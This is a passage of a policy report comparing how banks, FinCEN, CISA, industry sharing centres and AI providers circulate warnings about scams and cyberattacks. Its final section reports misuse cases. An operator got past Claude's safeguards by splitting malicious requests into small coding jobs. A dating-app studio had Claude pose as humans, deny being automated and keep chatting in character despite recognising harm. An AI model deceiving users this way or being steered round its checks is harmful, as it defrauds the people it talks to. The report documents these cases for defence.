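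Reports came from two main groups, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them*. Money services businesses, most of them connected to cryptocurrency, filed 18,568 reports covering $5.5 billion. Banks and similar institutions filed 13,810 covering $6.4 billion. These figures imply an average of about $296,000 per report for the first group and $463,000 for the second.

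FinCEN described the $12.7 billion total in the analysis as financial activity tied to suspected scams, but The Record reported it as money stolen from Americans. The losses could be well below the total because some reports concern payments that the bank stopped or recalled, and because two institutions can report the same dollars. For example, if a victim wires money from a bank to a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it on from there to the scammer, the bank and the exchange can each report it. The losses could also be above the total because many victims' payments never prompted a report.

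The analysis showed cryptocurrency businesses and banks what the other group sees. Cryptocurrency businesses often know the address that receives the money, and can notice when many victims pay the same one. Banks see how a victim raises the money. Customers emptied their savings, sold investments, cashed in retirement accounts and then borrowed, a sequence that looks abnormal even though each step can look normal. One man withdrew nearly $150,000 from his retirement account, refinanced his mortgage, opened a credit line on his home and took out a personal loan, all on the advice of someone he took for a romantic partner. Lenders had turned him down for personal loans twice.

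Banks often discovered the scams in the sample only after major losses, as PYMNTS notes, although in some cases they talked the customer out of paying or recalled the money in time. So the 2023 alert had led to a great many reports without reliably warning banks early enough to act. The analysis does give banks an earlier sign to look for, since a customer who suddenly borrows against everything he owns can set off an alarm before the last transfer.

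On 9 November 2026, FinCEN brought together financial institutions, digital asset firms and law enforcement to exchange information on the finances of scam centres, and urged firms to review the alert and the analysis, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Hosts Public-Private Exchange Event to Combat Transnational Scam Centers* (2026).

### Why the count cannot measure the crime

FinCEN counted 590 reports in October 2023 and 2,482 in December 2025, but cautioned that wider use of the key term may explain part of the rise.

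ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026) gives an average monthly increase of 10.9 percent in the number of reports and 18 percent in the sums involved. Steady growth of 10.9 percent a month would have taken 590 reports to nearly 8,700 by December 2025. The actual figure was 2,482, which corresponds to steady growth of about 5.7 percent a month. Both rates can be right, because an average of monthly changes exaggerates growth when the numbers fluctuate. If reports rise by half one month and fall by a third the next, the total is unchanged but the average change is plus 8 percent. The average may include one very large jump from the first weeks after the alert, when hardly any banks had begun to use the code.

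Even the fourfold rise from 590 to 2,482 has several possible explanations. The number of reports that carry a key term is a product of three things:

*R* = *N* × *d* × *t*

*N* is the number of scams that pass through a reporting firm, *d* is the share that the firm recognises and reports, and *t* is the share of those reports that include the key term. FinCEN observes only *R*. The next table uses invented values for *N*, *d* and *t* to show how different situations produce almost the same count.

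| Situation | Scams (*N*) | Recognised and reported (*d*) | Key term used (*t*) | Reports (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 5,900 | 20% | 50% | 590 |
| December 2025, if only the crime grew | 24,820 | 20% | 50% | 2,482 |
| December 2025, if the crime did not grow | 5,900 | 50% | 84% | 2,478 |
| December 2025, if all three grew | 10,000 | 31% | 80% | 2,480 |

In the third row, the alert would have worked well, since banks would be catching more than twice the share of scams. In the second, the alert would have changed nothing and the crime would have quadrupled. A government that sees only the last column could not tell whether the alert had worked. It would also be tempted to read a rising count as evidence of a growing threat and publish another alert, which would push the count up again.

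Some of the unknowns can be measured. FinCEN could estimate *t* by searching the narratives for reports that describe the scam but lack the code. The same search of reports from before September 2023, when the code did not exist, would provide the baseline that the analysis lacks. Estimating *d* is harder because it requires a list of scams that does not come from the banks, which victims' complaints to the FBI could provide. Investigators could directly measure what banks miss by taking a sample of these victims and checking whether their banks had filed a SAR. Only an agency with access to both sets of records could do this.

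Outside evidence can also help explain changes in the number of reports. In a different FinCEN study, reports of suspected human smuggling peaked at 29,266 in 2024 and fell by 62 percent to 11,018 in 2025, according to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026). Illegal crossings of the south-western border, which are counted separately, also fell sharply over the same period. FinCEN had issued its alert on human smuggling in January 2023, so banks had known for two years what to report. The most likely explanation is that there was less smuggling, though changes in bank staff's attention could also have played a part. Investment scams and deepfakes have no comparable official count.

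### Faster exchanges between banks and government

An alert gives every institution the same information and takes months or years to prepare. US law also provides three narrower channels, two of them named after parts of section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001.

Section 314(a) lets investigators ask all the banks about a named person. Suppose police have credible evidence that a man in Ohio launders money for a voice-cloning gang but do not know where he banks. They apply to FinCEN, which checks the request and passes his name to institutions across the country, normally in a batch sent every two weeks. Each institution has two weeks to search its recent accounts and transactions and report whether it found a match. If there is a match, the police learn which bank to approach, but they still need a subpoena or another legal order to get his records.

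In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests from 114 agencies. The requests named 6,883 people or businesses and went to 13,887 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches, or about nine for each name. Terrorism was the subject of 58 requests, and money laundering was the subject of the rest. The channel is quick and precise, but investigators must already have a suspect to use it, so it cannot reveal a new method.

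Section 314(b) is a safe harbour that lets registered institutions ask each other about customers, and participation is voluntary. Suppose the grandfather's bank becomes suspicious an hour after his transfer. It can call the receiving bank, learn that six other pensioners paid the same account that day, and explain that its own customer believed he was paying bail. Neither bank could have established the fraud so quickly alone, and they may be able to file one joint SAR that covers what both of them know.

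About 1,690 of the roughly 7,200 registered institutions mentioned such sharing in the narrative of a SAR in fiscal year 2025. They did so in some 65,480 SARs, or 1.4 percent of the year's total. Actual use may be higher, because a bank can consult another and then decide that the transaction was innocent, or report it without mentioning the consultation. Still, the figures suggest that most SARs reflect what one institution knew. FinCEN encouraged more such sharing in its release on scam centres, which makes sense because banks see the borrowing and exchanges see where the money goes.

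The remaining channel, FinCEN Exchange, is a series of voluntary meetings where selected firms and agencies discuss one subject at FinCEN's invitation. Events in fiscal year 2025 covered cartels, fentanyl, Iran, fraud and how technology could help address scams. Unlike a published document, the meetings let officials answer questions and explain what they need in a report. FinCEN calls the programme one of the "critical feedback loops" between the government and financial institutions, but its annual review gives no measure of whether the reports of firms that attended improved afterwards. FinCEN could use the November 2026 meeting on scam centres to find out, by comparing the reports of firms that took part with those of similar firms that did not.

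### What banks hear about their own reports

A bank that files 10,000 SARs a year almost never finds out which of them were useful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in reviews published in 2019, 2022 and 2024 that the agencies that use the reports rarely record how they use them. An investigator who finds a phone number in a SAR and arrests someone three months later has no routine way of noting that the SAR helped, so there is nothing to send back to the bank. In 2019 GAO recommended that FinCEN look for ways to more consistently publish data on the reports' usefulness. The 2020 act then required the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on its use of the reports, and GAO found in 2022 that the statistics needed improvement.

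Surveys of users have been used instead, with response rates that GAO found to be between 2 and 10 percent. FinCEN's survey for fiscal year 2025 drew about 1,400 replies from people who search the database. Of those who replied, 91 percent considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, 90 percent had found new leads in it and 86 percent had used it to open a new investigation or examination. According to a footnote, the results may be less useful because response rates were below 80 percent and there was no analysis of who did not reply.

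The low response rate leaves the overall satisfaction rate very uncertain. If 10 percent of users reply, the top of the range GAO found, and 91 percent of those are satisfied, the satisfied share of all users could be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. People who use the data every day are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true figure is probably lower than 91 percent. The questions also cover the database as a whole, so a favourable answer might reflect the cash reports rather than the SARs. It doesn't show whether a particular bank's narratives are good or whether a particular alert improved them.

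Cases that somebody has traced provide better evidence. FinCEN reviewed 37 successful prosecutions for its annual awards. Investigators in those cases had gone through 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, an average of 437 reports per case. The cases led to 96 convictions and the seizure of $1.1 billion. Agencies chose to nominate these successes, so they show what the reports can do at their best rather than what they usually do. When hundreds of reports contribute to one case, it is hard to tell how much any of them mattered, which is part of why feedback is difficult.

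The tax investigators record whether a case began with a filing and whether the filing was a SAR or a cash report, and they publish the results every year, so regular measurement is possible. If other agencies did the same and kept the key terms with the record, FinCEN could work out which alerts had led to cases. It could then compare the deepfake code with the mail-theft code, for example, by results instead of by volume.

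Recent reforms have focused on reducing the burden of filing. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators told institutions that they need not file a SAR merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to the $10,000 reporting limit, and need not document each decision not to file. The rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would go further in the same direction. If these changes reduce defensive reports, analysts will have fewer reports to review. The changes will also make the counts harder to compare over time, because a fall in reports after 2025 could reflect the new rules rather than less crime. Neither change would require the government to tell banks more about the reports it receives.

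### Reports that cross borders

Fraud of this kind often crosses borders, but a SAR goes only to the country where the bank files it. FIUs share information with each other through their worldwide network, the Egmont Group. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN received 1,131 requests from foreign units, sent 1,115 responses and made 539 requests of its own. Units also share information without being asked. FinCEN received 888 such disclosures and sent 359.

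Most of this information supports particular investigations, but some reaches banks in general form. The student aid alert, for example, drew on information from foreign FIUs as well as US bank reports. FinCEN also holds a symposium with its Canadian counterpart, FINTRAC, which British and Australian officials attended in fiscal year 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that most countries follow in their laws against money laundering. In December 2025 it published a paper on AI and deepfakes. International attention can help FIUs describe the same methods in the same terms, but it does not connect their databases. FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD is a code for a US form. If one gang submits the same AI-generated face to banks in Toronto and Chicago, the two reports go into separate national databases, and the match comes to light only if one unit asks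 the other for information or volunteers it.

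## How cyber agencies and industry sharing centres circulate warnings

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the industry sharing centres circulate written warnings along with the traces that attacks on computer networks leave behind. Software can compare these traces, so network attacks are easier to connect than a case where one gang sends the same AI-generated face to banks in two countries and a person has to notice the match. CISA and the centres can tell other firms about a malicious website within minutes, but they have much less to pass on about a persuasive phone call.

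### Indicators and how machines exchange them

These traces are called indicators. Common examples are the internet address an attacker connects from, the domain name of a fake website, and the hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of a malicious file.

Suppose criminals copy a credit union's login page, put it at a slightly misspelled address and email the link to customers. The misspelled address is an indicator. Any firm that loads it into its email filter can stop the message without knowing who sent it.

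Before a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, companies had no readily available way to exchange such details with the government, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*. (The law and the agency have the same abbreviation.) CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to provide one. Joining is free and voluntary. The fake address would travel through it like this:

1. The credit union's security software writes the address in STIX, a standard format with fields for what the trace is and how it relates to an attack.
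2. Its computer sends the file to CISA through TAXII, a standard method for exchanging such files.
3. Software at CISA looks for personal information and refers doubtful items to an analyst. CISA also hides the identity of the credit union.
4. CISA puts the indicator into one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is for all participants, and one is for outside organisations that have signed a closer agreement.
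5. Other participants' computers fetch it, and their firewalls or email filters start to block the address.

An analyst reading banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs) can recognise the same crime in two reports that have no number in common, such as one about a man who emptied his savings after a call from his "granddaughter" and another about a woman and her "nephew". Software that matches indicators can't do this, but it can check millions of items overnight, while somebody has to read each narrative. Indicators, unlike SARs, also go on to other firms.

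### Advisories and the list of exploited flaws

The joint advisory is the cybersecurity counterpart of a FinCEN alert. CISA writes these with other agencies, often including the FBI, the National Security Agency and foreign partners. The advisories draw on investigations of break-ins, reports from companies, and intelligence. They publicly describe how the attackers work, usually in the terms of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and include indicators and advice on defence.

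CISA officials told auditors from the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), that they clear such publications with the agency that supplied the information (*CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025). CISA also sends machine-readable versions of many of its publications through AIS, so a firm can have its software block the listed addresses while its staff read about the method.

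CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue is a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identification number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, and a clear remedy, usually an update. In 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines. Everyone else can use the list for free to decide which flaws to fix first, which is necessary when vendors release many fixes at once. In September 2026 Microsoft published fixes for nearly 1,000 flaws at once, and CISA warned that attackers were exploiting two of them, The Record reported.

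CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are using comes close to an ideal loop between private reports and government alerts, because after one break-in is reported, every other user of the software can learn exactly what to do. It is hard to measure whether the catalogue makes them act faster. Firms would probably hurry to fix many of the listed flaws anyway, so a simple comparison of listed and unlisted flaws overstates the catalogue's effect.

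A fairer test would also compare organisations that have to obey the deadlines with those that don't. In an invented example, agencies fix unlisted flaws in 60 days and listed ones in 20, while private firms take 120 and 90. That means agencies fix listed flaws 40 days sooner than unlisted ones, and firms fix them 30 days sooner. The order would then account for about 10 of the agencies' 40 days. The other 30 could come from the catalogue's advice or from the listed flaws being more dangerous, and this comparison can't separate the two.

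### What the audits found

The 2015 law required inspectors general to review the sharing of cyber threat information every two years, so AIS is better documented publicly than most warning systems. The table shows the number of organisations connected directly to AIS and the number of indicators that CISA shared through it. The indicator count includes defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

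| Year | Direct participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65 percent from 2020 to 2024, with federal agencies dropping from 52 to 18 and other organisations from 252 to 87. DHS OIG blamed inadequate outreach by CISA. The decline may overstate the loss, since some firms receive the same indicators through a sharing centre or a commercial security product and are not counted.

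The volume of shared items depends heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022, partly because a federal partner that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part, CISA said, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal collection.

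The 2024 total is the sum of three collections, and the company accounts for about 4.4 million items in each of the two large ones, which suggests that most of its indicators were counted twice. If so, CISA shared closer to 5 million distinct items than 10 million. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not far above the 2023 total.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. That could still be good value if the indicators stop serious attacks. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

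Quality has been harder to fix. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) covers 2019 and 2020, when volume was rising fast. The eight organisations the auditors interviewed said most indicators lacked the context that recipients needed to act. Someone who receives only an internet address can't tell why it is considered malicious or whether the attacker still uses it. Some indicators wrongly pointed to harmless sites, so CISA improved a list of addresses that AIS should never distribute.

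CISA also could not support its claim that it had increased the number of indicators by more than 162 percent between 2019 and 2020. The auditors could not trace the numbers to their source because the records they received were incomplete and contradictory. CISA staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor for a count.

In March 2022 CISA introduced a new version of its Automated Indicator Sharing service, with an "opinion score" that shows whether other sources support an indicator, so recipients can ignore the weaker ones. By the 2025 audit, complaints had shifted from the number of indicators to the difficulty of sorting them. Organisations wanted indicators relevant to their own sector, and many of their security products still didn't handle the latest formats well.

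The Treasury's security operations centre, which protects the department's own networks, did not use AIS in 2023 or 2024. It had found too many indicators it could not act on and judged that the new version had not solved this, according to Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026). Instead, it received CISA's indicators through a commercial-style aggregator, which combines many sources. The centre also complained that trusted organisations pass on information without checking it. This weakens any score based on corroboration, because an error three firms copied from a fourth can look like an independent finding by all four.

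In Takáts's model of crying wolf, banks report too much because they fear fines. AIS has no fines, yet it had a similar problem. A participant with the right software can send an indicator with almost no effort, and everyone who receives it has to check it.

For the 2025 audit, auditors asked 135 participants for their views on AIS and heard from ten, none of them a federal agency. Those interviewed called it useful and effective. The response rate of 7.4 percent is as poor as those of the government's surveys on the usefulness of SARs. The auditors also checked 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 and judged them timely and adequate, but that is a tiny sample from more than 11 million.

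None of this shows how many attacks the indicators stopped. Firewalls can record each time they block an address, so participants could report how often a shared indicator produced a match and whether the match was a real attack. These results would show whether shared warnings help block real attacks, and would give the sender of each indicator the feedback that banks rarely get on their reports.

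In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a few critical infrastructure partners through a smaller programme. It shut the programme that December after officials concluded that its assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff.

### Sharing centres and their labels

Unlike AIS, an industry sharing centre, or ISAC, serves firms that use similar systems and face similar attackers, and its staff know those firms. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) serves banks, insurers and other financial firms. If a member bank finds that a caller has talked its help desk into resetting an employee's password, it can describe the trick to the centre, which can warn the other members without naming the bank. This protects the bank's reputation, but members lose one way to judge how reliable the report is.

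A Treasury office that helps protect the financial sector sends warnings to other agencies by email and through FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre. It issued 118 products in 2023 and 2024, including 19 notices coordinated with FinCEN. These notices combine indicators and other information on cyber-enabled financial crime, some of it from the financial industry's own reports. It is rare for one document to draw on both the bank reporting system and the cyber warning system.

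Each product carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that indicate how widely recipients may share it. The table shows the labels and how the Treasury office used them.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Treasury office's products, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it | 0 |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation | 0 |
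| AMBER | The organisation and its clients | 110 |
| GREEN | Peers and partners in the sector or community, but not the public | 8 |
| CLEAR | Anyone | 0 |

These limits encourage firms to share, because a bank that describes its own weakness wants to know who will read about it. The Treasury office had found firms reluctant to share in earlier years, but it reported no such reluctance in 2023 and 2024, after financial regulators and other agencies agreed on how to treat non-public information.

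The labels also keep warnings inside one industry. A bank that received one of the 110 AMBER products could not send it to a phone company or a voice-cloning service without the source's permission, even though those companies have the information the bank lacks in a cloned-voice fraud. FinCEN's public alerts take longer to prepare, but anyone can read them.

The process can still be quick. On 30 December 2024 the Treasury's security centre passed the office a warning, labelled AMBER+STRICT, about a threat it had found. The office sent the indicators to the financial sector four days later, on 3 January 2025, even with a public holiday in between.

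### The multi-state centre after federal funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Its members range from state agencies with professional security teams to towns where one person looks after all the computers. The Center for Internet Security reported that 80 percent of local governments in a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees.

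A list of malicious addresses is of little use to such members unless somebody else acts on it. A large bank can load indicators into its own systems and investigate the matches, but a county clerk needs a service that blocks the addresses or a person to phone.

Until 2025, CISA supported the sharing centre through a cooperative agreement with the non-profit Center for Internet Security. It then replaced the agreement with grants, free tools and direct help for individual state and local governments. The non-profit warned that cuts would leave these governments exposed to foreign attackers.

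The change affects more than members' services. Grants and tools can help a town defend itself, but a centre also compares incidents across towns. If members leave or stop reporting, the centre sees fewer attacks and has less to warn the others about. The centre still operates and is taking part in the AI pilot with OpenAI, which will test whether software can do some of the work that small governments have no staff for. Participants will use the software to find flaws, check that they are real and decide which to fix first.

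### Mandatory reports and the people to read them

Until the final rule under the 2022 incident reporting act (CIRCIA) takes effect, only civilian federal agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay, according to SC Media.

Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. CISA held town halls in June 2026 to hear more, and these offered clues to how it might settle the open questions, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October.

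The 72-hour limit will run from when a company reasonably believes a serious incident has happened. This is much shorter than the limit for SARs. That suits network attacks, because the same intruder may already be inside another company, but reports filed this early will contain more guesses.

On 9 November, CISA published a new voluntary form with questions on whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker). Mascellino reported that CISA hopes the extra detail will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look separate. CISA has not announced whether companies will use the same form under the new rule.

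Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have left since the start of 2025 through dismissals and resignations, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). They include the official who drove a programme for warning organisations about ransomware. Several members of Congress have asked GAO to find out how the cuts have affected the agency's work. CISA's budget has also shrunk.

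CISA has started recruiting again. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that about 250 people were waiting for security clearances in September 2026. They would replace about a quarter of those who left. In June, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had described the agency as "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 jobs. Some of the newcomers will rebuild core teams, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, while CISA also sets up a new structure for coordinating with industry.

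CISA also had no confirmed director or nominee in early November. Nick Andersen had been acting director since February and was nearing the legal time limit on such appointments. A former official told Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, that morale had improved under Andersen. Another expert argued in the same article that a confirmed director would help the agency compete for its priorities at the White House, where the reporting rule was pending.

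Staff shortages hurt analysis first. Computers can pass on indicators with few staff, but an analyst has to notice that five companies have described the same trick. In 2022, long before the recent cuts, DHS OIG cited insufficient staffing as one reason for the poor quality of AIS. If the new rule brings in many more reports and the teams stay small, CISA could get better coverage without producing more typologies.

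### The AI security playbook

CISA's playbook on incidents in AI systems, published in January 2025, came out of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a CISA programme in which the agency plans defences with companies and foreign partners. The playbook explains the legal protections for sharing information and what CISA may do with that information.

According to CISA, about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. They took part in two tabletop exercises, hosted by Microsoft and the data company Scale AI, in which participants talked through an invented incident. Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI endorsed the playbook in CISA's announcement. Most of them sell security, and only Stability AI is known mainly for making generative models.

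A count of the incidents that companies have shared under the playbook would show whether they use it. In its announcements, CISA promised regular updates and invited comments by email, but did not promise a count. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary, so a company can keep an incident quiet. The AI-ISAC that the White House wants would face the same difficulty.

### A phone call without a technical trace

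None of these channels suits the voice-clone call to the grandfather. The 2015 law defines a cybersecurity threat, roughly, as an action "on or through an information system" that could harm the security of such a system, according to Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). The call harms the grandfather's savings, but the phone network and the bank's computers work as they should.

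The same voice clone could fit the definition if the caller used it to pose as an employee and ask a company's help desk for a new password. The law's definition of an indicator includes any method of "causing users to unwittingly enable the defeat of security controls", which describes this call well. The table compares the two calls.

| Channel | Call to the grandfather | Call to the help desk |
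|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | No network address or file to match | Could carry the address from which the caller later logs in |
| Joint advisory | Could describe the method, but the victim runs no network | Could describe the method and the defence, such as calling the employee back |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | No software flaw to list | None, unless the intruder goes on to exploit one |
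| Financial sharing centre | Could warn banks about the script and the payment pattern | Could warn members the same day |
| Multi-state centre | Little use, as its members are governments | Useful, since town halls have help desks too |
| AI security playbook | Poor fit, because nobody attacked the voice-cloning service | Poor fit, for the same reason |
| Mandatory reporting rule | No report | A report, if the law covers the company and the damage is serious |

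An employee who pays out millions after a video call with a fake chief financial officer falls between these two cases. No computer control has failed, because the employee was authorised to make the payment. The company may treat it as a cyber incident, a fraud or both, and whether the case reaches CISA, FinCEN or neither may depend on which office handles it.

A written warning about the help-desk call doesn't have to establish whether the voice was cloned. ATT&CK already has an entry for phishing by voice, and CISA's new form can record the call as social engineering, so analysts could count such incidents either way.

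The grandfather's call does leave two details that a machine could match, the caller's phone number and the account that received the money. Banks could check the account against a shared list before they release a payment, much as a firewall checks an address. But the list would need better evidence than AIS often had, because a wrong entry could stop an innocent person's wages instead of just blocking a harmless website, as an error in AIS does.

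## What AI companies see and whom they tell

In the fraud on the grandfather, the voice-cloning service holds the student's voice sample, the typed script and the account of the customer who combined them, none of which his bank or CISA has. A bank that suspects a crime of this size must file a SAR, but an AI provider mostly decides for itself whether to investigate, whom to tell and what to publish.

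### How a provider finds misuse

Software does most of the searching. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists. A classifier scores how likely a message is to break a rule, such as the one against fraud. A reasoning model can assess a longer conversation in context. Hash-matching finds copies of known illegal files. Human reviewers then look at difficult cases. Tips also come in from users and other companies.

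Software that judges one message at a time can miss a scheme whose parts look harmless. An operator in Iran asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help with malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but the safeguards worked less consistently once the operator split the work into small web-development jobs. Investigators therefore also look for groups of accounts that use the same servers or follow the same routine.

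Finding the account doesn't always identify the criminal. Resellers buy access to a model and pass on requests from many unrelated customers. Some criminals use stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, so the provider's records point to the victim of the theft. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests for investigators to review.

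A provider that confirms misuse can refuse requests, close accounts, update its software to recognise the method, publish what it found, or tell another company or the police. Closing accounts may not work for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

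### A network of fake dating apps

One fraud in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude wrote the messages for most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each.

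The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to handle the video calls and social media follows that Claude could not. Users bought coins to keep chatting. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated and to deflect requests for calls or photos. Other software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

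A reviewer reading one of these chats would have thought it came from an ordinary role-play or companion service. The fraud was in how the apps advertised and charged, which the chats didn't show. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it kept replying in character.

Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and explained how the apps hid features during store review. It also notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used to suggest replies and make profile pictures. It published for everyone else the web domains, a server address, two app package names and ten of the apps' brand names.

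A firewall can block those domains, but the published list is much less useful to banks. The apps could send payments to outside processors, yet the list includes no processor or receiving account. A bank could at most search its customers' payments for the ten brand names.

### Scam operations in Cambodia

A tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a network of accounts that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to forge passports and legal notices, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). Other users wrote job advertisements, recorded workers' debts and translated conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests some of the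 scammers were victims of forced labour.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared indicators with industry partners and authorities. Its public report contains no phone numbers, web addresses or bank accounts, so a bank can learn the method from it but gets no identifiers to match against its records. The scammers' messages suggested they had contacted hundreds of targets and taken thousands of dollars from some of them, but OpenAI could not verify this.

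Scammers' chats can identify their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write status reports that listed each victim's name, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, meaning the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. With that list, a bank could have called its customers before they paid. OpenAI published a redacted excerpt, and its account does not mention any warning to the people named.

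Another group in the February report posed as lawyers who recover money for fraud victims. One website linked to the group imitated the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, and its "file a complaint" button led to an impostor's Telegram account. Complaints made there never reached the FBI, which lost information it could have used in its alerts. The FBI had warned the public about this scheme in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI cited the warning but did not say whether the warning had helped it find the accounts.

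### Break-ins and stolen data

Break-ins leave more traces that other firms can match. Anthropic disrupted several groups that it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Most of the confirmed break-ins linked to the operator began with these credentials. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The thieves also stole API keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

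The French-speaking operator also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. Banks would want those card numbers so they could cancel the cards. Anthropic reported that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves open whether any bank received the numbers.

Google can see both how attackers use its Gemini model and what they do to their victims, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published in May, draws on both kinds of evidence. It includes the first case in which Google believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

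Microsoft and Anthropic each saw part of another operation. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later Anthropic reported that a group it links to Russian espionage had used the same method, and had built and run its tools with Claude. Analysts can connect the two reports because they describe the same method. The fake dating apps left few such traces outside the chats, so the other AI companies depended on Anthropic to tell them about the apps.

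### What AI companies tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives AI companies a regular channel for such exchanges. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members share information about flaws in models (such as a prompt that gets round the safeguards), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access) and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

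The agreement focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it may not cover ordinary scams. Companies can still tell each other about fraud directly, as Anthropic did. Banks and phone companies, which could stop a scammer's payments and calls, are not members of the forum.

### How threat reports differ from bank reports

AI providers' threat reports are public and often vivid, and Anthropic's include cases in which its own safeguards failed. But threat reports are much less useful than suspicious activity reports (SARs) for counting crime.

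| | SAR | AI provider's threat report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the cases | The law requires a report on suspicious transactions above a threshold | The company |
| Deadline | Normally 30 days | None |
| Fixed fields | Type of crime, amounts, dates, suspects, accounts | None shared between companies |
| Readers | FinCEN and investigators | Anyone |
| Source of the loss figures | Payment records | Often the criminals' own messages |

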